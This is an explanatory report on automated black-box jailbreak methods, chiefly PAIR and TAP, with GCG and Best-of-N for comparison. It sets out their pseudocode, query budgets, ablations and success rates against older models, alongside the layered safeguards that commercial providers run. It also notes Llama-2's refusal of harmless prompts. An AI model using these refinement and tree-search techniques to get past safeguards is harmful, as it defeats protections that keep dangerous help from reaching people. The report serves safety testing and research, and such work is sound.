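# Automated black-box jailbreaks: prompt refinement, tree search and the safeguards around language models

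## What a black-box jailbreak is, and what stands between a user and a harmful answer

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that makes a language model give help its developer has forbidden. In a black-box jailbreak, the attacker finds these prompts by sending messages and reading the replies, without seeing the model's internal workings. People first did this by hand. From 2023, researchers automated the search by having a second language model write a prompt, receive the reply and revise the prompt until an attempt succeeds or it reaches a message limit. Developers can use such searches to test their own products, but someone who wants the forbidden help could use the same software.

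Developers forbid their models from giving some kinds of help because that help could cause harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that this ability could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The same ability helps a researcher developing a new medicine, and the researcher and the weapon builder may ask very similar questions.

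Definitions of a jailbreak differ over what the attacker gets past. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it as a prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, and places it among attacks on "model-level defenses". Anthropic, in a 2026 post proposing a severity scale for jailbreaks, uses the word for prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards, including separate classifiers that run alongside the model. The wider definition fits commercial services better, because a user's message there usually passes through several protections besides the model.

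### The path of one request

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot on a commercial model and forbids it to reveal the ending of an unpublished detective novel. A user asks who the murderer is. The layers of safeguards around the chatbot in this example follow *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

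Account checks come first and concern the user more than the question. A provider may verify identity, restrict access by region, reserve some capabilities for approved customers and look for suspicious patterns of use. A user who fails these checks gets limited access or none. A provider can also act against an account later. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. Bans hinder an automated attack, which may need dozens of messages for each request, more than they hinder someone who tries a single prompt.

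The next safeguard is the input filter, a classifier that estimates whether a prompt breaks the rules. A developer can instruct a general language model to label text as harmful or harmless, which is quick to set up, or train a dedicated model, which takes longer but usually costs less to run. The filter may check more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, the checks on those two models also cover stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. In the publisher's case, an attached manuscript might cause a block even if the user only asked about commas.

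When a classifier blocks a request on Fable 5 or 5.1, the conversation moves by default to a less capable Claude model, which tries to answer, and the user is notified of the switch. If the user has turned this feature off, the conversation pauses. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that software calling the model directly receives a normal response marked as a refusal, with a label for the policy area.

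Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and the developer chooses the balance. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier, which in its own tests cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing how often it turns away honest users as well as how well it stops jailbreaks.

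If the prompt passes the input filter, it reaches the model along with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the earlier conversation. The model's own safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train it on examples of declined requests and reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. When this layer works, the user sees a refusal in ordinary prose, perhaps with an offer to discuss the novel's first chapter. According to the Frontier Model Forum, however, such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. If the manuscript is in the model's context, the model still has access to the murderer's name, and a user who rewords the question, splits it into steps or sets it in another context may get the model to reveal it.

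An output filter then checks the answer. Some classifiers do this while the model is still writing, so the user may see a few sentences appear before the answer stops. The output filter has an advantage over the input filter because an answer that helps the attacker must contain the murderer's name in some form, however innocent the question sounded. A developer can also attach a detector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text. In *Path to Astra*, its September 2026 account of preparing a new flagship model, OpenAI says it had added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with the earlier GPT-5.6.

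The last layer is offline monitoring, in which automated tools search the logs after a conversation has ended and staff may review what the tools flag. The user notices nothing at the time but may later find the account closed. Human review is slow and intrudes on users' privacy, though the Frontier Model Forum thinks people may judge ambiguous cases better than classifiers do. Logs can also reveal patterns that a check on a single message misses, such as a forbidden task divided among several accounts.

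Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, including those blocked over biology. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge is a small annoyance for an honest user, but it adds up for an attacker who expects most attempts to fail.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For a language model, the important part is usually the weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because an attacker who has them can calculate how a small change to the prompt would change the reply. Testers study white-box attacks to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

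A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can only query it. NIST calls these attacks the most practical because they use the interface that every customer has. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know a model's architecture without having its weights.

Some services return probabilities along with the text of a reply, and attacks on image classifiers have long used such scores to guide a search. The refinement attacks in this report use only the text, so hiding the probabilities does not stop them.

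### Jailbreaks before automated refinement

People wrote the first well-known jailbreaks by hand, setting up a scene or a role in which the forbidden answer seemed expected. The most famous, DAN or "Do Anything Now", was an attempt to get ChatGPT to ignore its safety rules, as Kumari recounts in *Explained*. Such prompts are readable and need no special access, but someone has to invent them.

Jailbreak templates also worked unevenly across models. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tried ten popular templates from a public collection on 100 forbidden requests. On average, the templates succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna, an open model, 20% with GPT-3.5 and 3% with GPT-4. They never succeeded with Llama-2 or the two Claude models tested. The researchers had picked the most successful templates, so a typical one would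 presumably have done worse.

In July 2023 a second approach replaced human invention with calculation. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's request as it was and searched for a string of extra text, a suffix, to put after it. They called the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Its aim is to make the model begin its reply with words of agreement, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. For a prompt x of n tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and a desired opening x\* of H tokens, the search minimises

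L(x₁…xₙ) = −log p(x\*ₙ₊₁…x\*ₙ₊ₕ | x₁…xₙ)

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's reply begins with the chosen words. A lower value means the model is more likely to agree.

The search is hard because text is made of discrete tokens. An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as they could a pixel, and trying every possible swap would take too long. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate how each swap would change the loss, and shortlists the most promising swaps for every position in the suffix. It then runs the model on a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process. An older method, AutoPrompt, fixed one position in advance at each step. Considering all positions at once made a large difference. On Vicuna, GCG produced the exact target string for 88% of 100 test items, against 25% for AutoPrompt.

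To get a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over several requests and several open models. They started with one request and added the next once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. These suffixes also worked on closed models that the researchers could only query. The best success rates were 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

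GCG needs the weights of at least one model and a great deal of computation. Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 rounds with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 queries for a single forbidden request. The attacker runs the model that receives these queries, so a commercial provider would see none of them, but someone has to pay for the computing. The resulting suffixes are often unreadable, and a person who looks at one learns little about why it worked.

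By late 2023, an attacker could write readable prompts by hand or generate prompts automatically using a model's weights. Refinement attacks, beginning with PAIR in October 2023, use a language model to write readable prompts and need only query access to the target model.

### Measuring an attack

The main result reported is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which the attack found a jailbreak within its query budget, according to a judge that is either a model or a fixed rule. The query budget is the maximum number of messages the attack may send to the target for one request. Chao and colleagues also report queries per success, the average number of messages used on the requests where the attack succeeded.

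If an attack has a budget of 20 messages for each of ten test requests and succeeds on six of them, after 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 20 messages, its success rate is 60% and its queries per success are 60 ÷ 6 = 10. The second figure leaves out the 80 messages used in the four failures. Counting those, the attacker sent 140 messages, or about 23 per jailbreak. With a budget of 10 messages per request, the same attack would have had a success rate of 40% and an average of 7 queries per success, so success rates are comparable only between attacks with comparable budgets.

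They also depend on the judge, and early studies used a crude one. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* counted an attempt as a success if the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases, so a nonsensical reply counted as a jailbreak. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reprints the list, which consists mostly of apologies and statements of inability.

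A prompt transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was found on. If three of the six successful prompts also work on a second model, the transfer rate is 50%, although they cover only three of the original ten requests. Transfer rates vary considerably with the set-up. When Chao and colleagues tested GCG prompts from Vicuna on a later version of GPT-4, with a different judge, 4% worked.

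A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many different forbidden requests. The six prompts in the example are not universal, because the attack fitted each to its own request. A single wording that worked on eight of the ten requests would come much closer, and it would worry a developer more, because anyone who obtained it could reuse it without running a search. Universal jailbreaks still exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models.

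### Getting past the model and getting past the system

Suppose the attack in the example ran against a model with no filters. The tester then adds an input filter and an output filter and sends the six successful prompts again. The input filter blocks three prompts, the output filter blocks two answers, and one answer gets through. The attack beat the model's refusal training on 60% of the requests and the whole system on 10%. Both figures are correct, but reporting 60% as the result for the whole system would overstate the danger by a factor of six.

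The 10% figure is probably too low, because replaying old prompts is a static test in which the attack could not adapt to the filters. In an adaptive attack, the search runs with the filters in place and can learn from blocked prompts. The filters still make the attacker's task harder, because a single prompt must look harmless to the input filter and draw out a useful answer that also passes the output filter. Rewording that hides the request from the input filter may also hide it from the model, which then answers a different question.

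Testers need to know which layer stopped an attempt, and some services show this. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes a classifier's stop, which carries a special marker, from an input validation error and from a refusal that the model writes itself. Testers also need to account for switches to a weaker model. If Fable 5's classifier fires and Opus 5 answers instead, the user gets a reply, but the classifier has still withheld Fable 5's abilities in biology. A judge that scored only the text might count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

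The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both one at a time and together. Separate tests locate the weak component, and combined tests can expose faults that arise only when working components interact. In much of the early research, outsiders tested commercial products by sending prompts to a public interface. They could not do either kind of test cleanly because they could not be sure what was behind the interface.

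The protections also vary with the subject. Anthropic's extra classifiers on Fable 5 and 5.1 cover offensive hacking, much of biology and a few other areas, but the company excludes fraud without malware from the scope of its cyber classifiers. The test set that Chao and colleagues used has 100 requests in ten broad categories, including disinformation. On a system guarded like Fable 5, many of those requests might face little more than the model's own refusal training, so a high score on them would be weak evidence of how well the system protects its knowledge of pathogens.

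## Attacker, target and judge: the refinement loop

Chao and colleagues introduced the refinement attack PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). One language model, the attacker, writes the prompts, and a judge scores the target's replies. The person running PAIR can access both the attacker and the target through ordinary customer interfaces.

A run begins with an objective, the forbidden request that the attacker must get the target to answer. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies and the judge scores the reply. If the score is too low, the program passes the prompt, the reply and the score back to the attacker, which writes a new prompt. Chao and colleagues took the idea from social engineering, in which a con artist adjusts a story to suit the victim's responses.

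### The problem and the algorithm

Chao and colleagues state the task as a search problem:

find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ∼ q_T(P)

P is the prompt, R is the reply and T is the target. The term q_T(P) is the set of replies the target might give to P, each with its probability, and ∼ means that R is one random draw from them. The judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. It reads the prompt as well as the reply because the prompt can supply context, and it also needs the objective because a fluent answer to some other question should not count.

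PAIR's attacker sees only the text of the reply, so two refusals may look much the same even if one prompt came much closer to success. GCG, the suffix search, can measure that difference. Some judges give slightly more guidance than a yes or no. Chao and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that rates replies from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as a jailbreak.

For a single chain of attempts, the algorithm is short:

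```
Input: objective O, maximum number of rounds K
C ← empty history
Repeat up to K times:
    P ← attacker's new prompt, given O and C
    R ← target's reply to P alone
    S ← judge's score for P and R
    If S counts as a jailbreak, return P and stop
    Add P, R and S to C
Return "none found"
```

Suppose a kitchenware shop forbids its chatbot to name rivals' products, and a tester gives PAIR the objective of getting it to name one. The attacker first asks which rival kettle compares best with the shop's own. The chatbot replies that it can discuss only the shop's range, and the judge scores this reply 1.

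The attacker then notes that the prompt asked openly for what the rule forbids, but that the chatbot still seems willing to talk about kettles. Its second prompt asks what features other kettles on the market have. The chatbot describes a rival's kettle with a built-in filter but leaves out the name, and the judge scores the answer 4. The attacker concludes that only the name is missing and that a customer might have a practical reason to need it. Its third prompt is written as if by someone who owns such a kettle and must identify the model to order a new filter. The chatbot names the model, the judge scores the answer 10, and the program returns the third prompt.

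### What each model remembers

The attacker needs the history to learn from failures. Without it, the attacker in the kettle example would have had no record that the chatbot would describe a rival's product, and it might have repeated its first question.

The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, without the earlier attempts, because Chao and colleagues define the problem so that the reply depends on P alone. The tester can therefore send a successful prompt again without repeating the failures that led to it. Starting a new conversation probably helps the attacker too, because a chatbot that had just declined to name a rival might identify the question about the filter as another attempt. The provider's logs, however, still contain all three messages.

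PAIR requires the attacker to write its assessment before the new prompt. A language model produces text one token at a time, each based on the text before it, so the written assessment can influence the prompt that follows. Researchers call this use of intermediate text chain-of-thought reasoning. In the example, the assessment connects "the chatbot described the kettle" to "ask for help identifying it".

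One model could play both attacker and target, but *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) gives a reason to keep them separate. A target can accurately diagnose why an attack on it failed and still refuse to turn the diagnosis into a stronger attack. A low success rate would then be hard to interpret, because the model might have resisted good attacks or refused to write any.

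The same unwillingness limits the choice of attacker. Chao and colleagues considered Llama-2 but found it so cautious that it often refused harmless prompts. They chose Vicuna, a less restrained model derived from Llama-2, and later used Mixtral, a larger open model. The problem persists with newer models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) ran PAIR with GLM-4.7-Flash as the attacker and had to switch off its reasoning mode, because the model refused the task when it reasoned first.

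### Breadth against depth

If the attacker starts a chain with a poor idea, it may keep refining that idea for all the remaining rounds. PAIR therefore runs several independent chains, which Chao and colleagues call streams. With N streams (the breadth of the search) of at most K rounds each (its depth), the query budget is N × K.

Chao and colleagues settled on 30 streams of up to three rounds, or at most 90 queries for each forbidden request. The streams share no history, so the attacker can't use feedback from one stream in another. They differ both because the attacker's output is random and because the researchers gave it three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical appeal and the endorsement of an authority. If a request uses all 90 queries, 30 of the prompts are first attempts written without feedback, and the other 60 respond to an earlier failure.

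The researchers chose this shape after testing streams of up to 12 rounds with Mixtral attacking Vicuna. The first or second query was the most likely to succeed, and each further round added less. One reason may be that the attacker's instructions already describe a strategy and include worked examples. The requests also differ in difficulty. The attacker succeeds on the easy ones right away, which leaves the harder ones for later rounds, so a low success rate in round eight does not prove that the feedback had stopped helping.

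Performance fell in streams longer than 50 rounds because the attacker got stuck in a loop and kept generating similar text. Repeating a prompt was especially wasteful because Chao and colleagues ran the target at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token, so the same prompt would normally get the same reply. When the history was about to exceed the amount of text the attacker could process, the program kept only the most recent turns, so the attacker could return to an idea that had failed much earlier.

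In Menon and Cheng's runs (*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, 2026), refinement also stalled because many rewritten prompts stayed so close in meaning to the original request that they still triggered a refusal.

### Results on the models of 2023

In their main experiment, Chao and colleagues used Mixtral as the attacker and tested PAIR on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. PAIR found jailbreaks for 88% of the requests on Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama-2, 3% on one Claude model and 0% on the other. These models are now long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

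PAIR improved most over earlier methods on GPT-4, where neither the hand-written templates nor the GCG suffixes had succeeded on more than 4% of requests. It had no such lead on GPT-3.5, because the GCG suffixes worked on 57% of requests.

PAIR also needed far less time and memory than GCG. A successful jailbreak of Vicuna took PAIR 34 seconds on average, cost about $0.03 in API fees and used 366 megabytes of memory on an ordinary processor. GCG took 1.8 hours and needed 72 gigabytes of memory on a specialised graphics card.

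PAIR's failed attempts used more queries than its successful ones. Its 88 successes on Vicuna took an average of ten queries each, or 880 in total. If each of the 12 failures used all 90 queries, they added 1,080, raising the average to about 22 queries per jailbreak. On GPT-4, the 52 failures alone would have used up to 4,680 queries. An attacker who wants one particular answer cannot know in advance whether the attack will succeed.

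The "twenty queries" in the paper's title come from its first version, which used 50 requests from an older test set and Vicuna as the attacker. In that version, PAIR succeeded on all 50 requests against Vicuna, 60% against GPT-3.5 and 62% against GPT-4, and successful attacks took 12 to 17 queries on average. The success rate against GPT-4 fell from 62% to 48% between versions, which shows how much the result depends on the requests and the attacker.

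Results from later studies vary even more. *Tree of Attacks* (2023), which introduced the tree-search method TAP, reports success rates for PAIR that differ from the original ones. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR against a smaller version of Vicuna, using three streams of three rounds and a strict judge, and it succeeded on 34% of 50 requests. Menon and Cheng allowed 20 rounds against the same model and got 17%. The attackers, budgets, judges and request sets all differed, so neither result is a failed replication of the 88%.

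Chao and colleagues attribute the poor results on Llama-2 and Claude to extensive safety training, and suggest that attacking such models may require manual changes to the attacker's instructions. The caution that protected Llama-2 from attack also made it refuse harmless prompts.

### What the attacker needs

Chao and colleagues ran ablations on PAIR, changing one part at a time to find out which parts mattered. Vicuna was the target throughout, and Mixtral was the attacker in the second group below.

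| Version of PAIR | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: Mixtral | 88% | 10.0 |
| Attacker: Vicuna | 78% | 20.0 |
| Attacker: GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |
| Default instructions | 93% | 13.0 |
| Without example prompts | 76% | 14.0 |
| Without self-assessment | 87% | 14.7 |

GPT-3.5 did worst as an attacker, although Chao and colleagues list it as by far the largest of the three. They suggest that its safety training made it less useful for attacking other models. They also had less control over its output, because its interface did not let them start the attacker's answer in the required format or stop it once the prompt was complete, as they could with an open model.

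Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the safety training from 22 open models before using them as attackers, so that refusals would not obscure their ability. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four attacks, including PAIR. The average success rate rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, and success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers used the best result from any of the four attacks for each pair, so the trend may not hold for PAIR alone. It does suggest that GPT-3.5's poor results were not due to a lack of ability.

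Removing the example prompts lowered PAIR's success rate by 17 percentage points. Chao and colleagues noticed that the attacker's prompts also became more direct and less inventive. Part of PAIR's success therefore came from what people already knew about persuasive prompts and had written into the attacker's instructions.

Removing the self-assessment lowered the success rate by six points, which is only weak evidence that self-assessment helps. The default version scored 93% in this comparison and 88% in the main results, with the same attacker and target, so two runs of apparently the same method differed by five points.

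The best approach depends on the models involved. When Chao and colleagues tried each of the three approaches separately on Vicuna, role-play found 82 jailbreaks, against 88 for all three together, and the authority approach was typically the weakest. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) used a different attacker, Llama-3.1-8B, against two small open models and found that the authority approach did best on both. On one of them, Mistral-7B, it worked on 69% of requests after three rounds, while at least one of the three approaches worked on 88%. A tester who had used only the best approach would have missed about a fifth of the requests that PAIR could break.

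### Refinement or repeated sampling

An attack with 90 tries can succeed without learning anything. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. So PAIR's success rate alone cannot show that its feedback works.

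Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed how far an attack can get without feedback. Their program made small random changes to the text of a request, sent each version to the target and stopped at the first harmful reply. With up to 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 versions, it succeeded on 50% with GPT-4o, at a cost of $9. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so luck played a part in many of the successes.

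Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of samples along a curve close to a power law, and used the first 1,000 samples to predict the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. For PAIR, the exact shape matters less than variety among the attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that in random sampling generally, the number of tries is meaningful only if the tries differ, whether through the prompts or through randomness in the target or its defences. Chao and colleagues ran their target at temperature zero, so almost all the variety had to come from the prompts the attacker wrote.

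When the target's answers vary at random, repeating the same request can work. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama-2 unchanged, 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature setting. At least one try succeeded on 50% of the requests according to their strict judge, although some of the replies were incoherent or off the point. PAIR, with at most nine queries per request, reached 8% on the same model. If every request had the same chance of success per try, a 50% success rate in 100 tries would correspond to about 6% in nine. If some requests were easier than others, the nine-try figure would be higher. PAIR may therefore have done no better on this model than repeating the requests unchanged would have.

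A fair test of refinement would compare success rates with and without feedback for the same number of queries. Maple and colleagues' results allow a limited version of this test, because they ran PAIR with a single stream and reported each depth separately. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate across the three approaches was 20% with one round, 40% with two and 59% with three. Three independent tries at 20% would give at most 49%, and less if the requests varied in difficulty, because a second success on an easy request adds nothing. Using each of the three approaches once, which also takes three queries, reached 48%. Feedback therefore seems to have added about ten percentage points on this model.

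Refinement made no visible difference on Qwen3-0.6B, the other target. One round succeeded on 31% of requests and three rounds on 67%, while three independent tries could have reached 68%. Using each of the three approaches once reached 66%. Both targets are small models with weak safeguards, and the test used 100 requests, so the comparison shows that refinement can help but not how much it would help on a stronger model.

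Menon and Cheng's comparison is less favourable to PAIR. They tested PAIR, with up to 20 rounds, against a method that rewrites each request once in a persuasive style. On three older open models, PAIR succeeded on 17%, 31% and 60% of requests, and the single rewrite on 16%, 25% and 61%. One well-chosen rewording achieved nearly all of PAIR's gain. The researchers ran each attack once and did not check their judge against human ratings, so small differences mean little, but an advantage as large as 20 rounds might suggest should still have been visible.

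*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) reports that feedback made an attacker more likely to write prompts with a lower loss, meaning the target was closer to complying. However, that attack had direct access to the loss, which PAIR does not. Panfilov and colleagues found that the choice of judge inside the loop made no difference to success when the attack had many attempts. If so, the judge's score probably contributes little to refinement, and any useful information is mostly in the target's reply.

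Refinement seems most useful when the first prompts fail but the replies show why. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports that its generated prompts failed when sent unchanged, and it used PAIR to improve them. Against a weak target, most of the success comes from the attacker's opening ideas and a few more tries. Neither was enough against the most resistant models that Chao and colleagues tested. One of the Claude models complied with none of the 100 requests, even when the attacker had 30 separate openings and two chances to revise each.

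## Branching and pruning: the tree of attacks

*Tree of Attacks*, the paper on TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), reports that PAIR wastes many of its queries. It found that many of the opening prompts in PAIR's separate streams followed nearly identical strategies, and that most of the attacker's prompts had drifted off topic, so even a willing target would not have supplied the forbidden information.

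TAP keeps PAIR's attacker, target and judge but organises the attempts as a tree. The attacker writes several new versions of each failed prompt instead of one. A check removes versions that no longer match the objective before they reach the target. The program sends the rest, scores the replies and continues only from the highest-scoring attempts.

### How one level of the tree works

Each node of the tree holds one prompt and the history of attempts that led to it. The search can continue from the newest nodes, called leaves. Three settings control the tree's shape. The branching factor b is the number of new prompts the attacker writes from each leaf, the width w is the largest number of leaves the program keeps after each level, and the depth d is the maximum number of levels. The researchers used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10.

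```
Input: objective O, branching factor b, width w, depth d
Start a tree with one leaf that has an empty history
Repeat for up to d levels:
    For each leaf, with history C:
        attacker writes b new prompts, given O and C
        each becomes a new leaf with its own copy of C
    Delete every leaf whose prompt is off-topic for O
    For each remaining leaf, with prompt P:
        R ← target's reply to P alone
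        S ← judge's score for R, given O
        If S counts as a jailbreak, return P and stop
        Add P, R and S to that leaf's history
    If more than w leaves remain, keep the w with the highest scores
Return "none found"
```

GPT-4 was the judge and, with different instructions, also did the topic check. For that check, it received only the prompt and the objective, and answered yes or no to whether both asked for the same information, ignoring any story around the request.

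Suppose the tester from the kitchenware shop runs TAP with b = 2 and w = 2, again trying to make the chatbot name a rival's product. At the first level, the attacker generates two prompts, a question about which rival kettle is best and a question about which of the shop's own kettles is quietest. The topic check removes the second because a full answer would name no rival. The program sends the first prompt, the chatbot declines and the judge scores the reply 1.

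The attacker then writes two prompts based on that failure. One asks for a comparison of all the kettles on the market, and the other is written as if from a customer who owns another make and needs a new lid. Neither reply names a product, but they score 3 and 4, and the program keeps both leaves. The third level therefore has four candidates. The topic check removes one that asks only how to clean a lid, and the replies to the other three score 2, 5 and 6. The program deletes the leaf that scored 2 and branches from the other two. The reply to the first prompt it sends at the fourth level names a rival's kettle, and the search stops. The attacker has written 12 prompts, and the chatbot has received seven of them.

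PAIR is the special case in which b = 1 and the program prunes nothing. Each failed prompt has one successor, so the tree never has more than one leaf, and every prompt goes to the target. The 30 streams that Chao and colleagues recommend are 30 such trees, each up to three levels deep.

TAP resembles beam search, which keeps the best few candidates at each level. It also resembles Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model explores several lines of reasoning towards an answer. But each node in TAP is a complete jailbreak attempt that could succeed by itself, rather than a partial solution as in Tree of Thoughts.

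### The ceiling on queries

With b = 4, the first level has four candidates and the second has up to 16. From then on the program keeps at most ten leaves, so each later level has at most 40 candidates. Over ten levels the ceiling is

4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340

In general, the bound is the sum of b × min(bⁱ, w) for i from 0 to d − 1. *Tree of Attacks* also gives a simpler but looser bound, w × b × d, which comes to 400.

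The averages in the researchers' tests were far lower, mainly because the search stops at the first jailbreak. On seven of the nine targets, TAP sent between 12 and 29 messages per request, including failed searches. The first two levels contain at most 20 prompts, so an average of 22.5 on GPT-4 Turbo suggests that many searches ended near the top of the tree.

Failed searches also sent far fewer messages than the maximum. On Llama-2, TAP failed on 48 of 50 requests and averaged 66.4 messages over all 50, so the failed searches averaged at most about 69. The topic check could explain much of this gap. If it removed two of every three candidates, the tree would grow slowly and send roughly 63 messages over ten levels. That removal rate is a guess, though it fits the finding that most of the attacker's prompts were off-topic.

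Query counts cover only the messages that reach the target. TAP also calls the attacker and the topic check for every candidate, and the judge for every reply. With GPT-4 as the judge, the researchers put the total cost at less than $3 per request on each commercial model they list. Running all the candidates on one level in parallel can shorten the wait.

PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems, now includes a ready-made version of TAP called *TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack*. Its defaults are a branching factor of 2, a width of 3 and a depth of 5, which would allow at most 24 messages per request under the pseudocode above. A product that withstands a default run has therefore been tested with a much smaller search than the one in the original experiments.

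### Results against PAIR

The main comparison used 50 forbidden requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge for both TAP and PAIR. The TAP researchers produced the PAIR figures in their own runs. All the targets date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, so the results cover only older models.

| Target | TAP success | TAP mean queries | PAIR success | PAIR mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
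| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

TAP did better on every target and used fewer queries on most of them. Its largest lead was 40 percentage points, on GPT-4 Turbo. TAP also kept most of its success on most targets when the researchers added Llama Guard, a classifier that filtered the replies.

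However, TAP had a larger query budget than PAIR. PAIR failed on all 50 Llama-2 requests with an average of exactly 60 queries, which implies a limit of 60 per request, while TAP's limit was 340. The researchers chose TAP's settings so that it would send about as many queries as the baselines, as the conference slides for *Tree of Attacks* also explain. TAP's averages are similar or lower on most targets, but it could keep sending queries for a difficult request long after PAIR had reached its limit.

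The difference in query counts matters most for Claude 3 Opus, where TAP sent more than twice as many queries as PAIR on average. Some of TAP's 36-point lead there may come from the extra queries. On GPT-4o, TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR with less than half as many queries, so extra queries are a less plausible explanation for its lead.

The size of TAP's lead also depends on the judge. When the researchers rated the replies themselves, without knowing which attack had produced them, the lead on GPT-4 fell from 30 points to 14 (74% against 60%). On GPT-4o it grew from 16 points to 26 (88% against 62%). TAP still did better on all nine targets, though on Vicuna by only one request.

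After finishing their other experiments, the researchers used an unrestricted model to write 123 new requests to check that they had not tuned TAP to the 50 test requests. TAP succeeded on 89% of the new requests with GPT-4 and 85% with GPT-4 Turbo, while PAIR succeeded on 60% and 52%. The new requests were reworded variants of the old ones, so they covered few new subjects.

Llama-2 was resistant to both attacks, but it was not secure. GCG, which uses the model's weights, succeeded against it on 54% of the requests. Refinement by a fairly weak attacker had failed to find the prompts that worked.

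### Separating branching from pruning

The researchers tested two reduced versions of TAP on GPT-4 Turbo. One kept the branching but dropped the topic check, and the other kept the topic check but set b to 1. In the main comparison, they tested PAIR, which has neither feature, on the same target and requests, so its result can be compared with these two.

| Version | Branching | Topic check | Success | Mean queries |
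|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | yes | yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without topic check | yes | no | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | no | yes | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | no | no | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching increased success more than the topic check did, adding 28 points without the check and 36 with it. The topic check mainly reduced the number of queries, and added only four points to success without branching.

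Since a single chain sends few messages, the researchers ran 40 chains for each request when testing the version without branching, and counted a success if any of them worked. This version failed on 26 requests. It sent about 1,655 messages in total, so the failed requests used at most 64 each on average, or fewer than two per chain. Most chains must have ended almost immediately, probably because a chain has only one candidate at each step and one off-topic prompt leaves nothing to continue from. In the full version, three other candidates may remain, so part of the benefit of branching is that the search can continue after the topic check removes a prompt.

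Pruning off-topic prompts saves queries, and it also raises the success rate from 72% to 84%. *Tree of Attacks* attributes the higher success rate to the limit of ten leaves that the search can keep at the end of each level. Without pruning, off-topic prompts can take those ten places, and the program then deletes on-topic prompts that might have led to a jailbreak.

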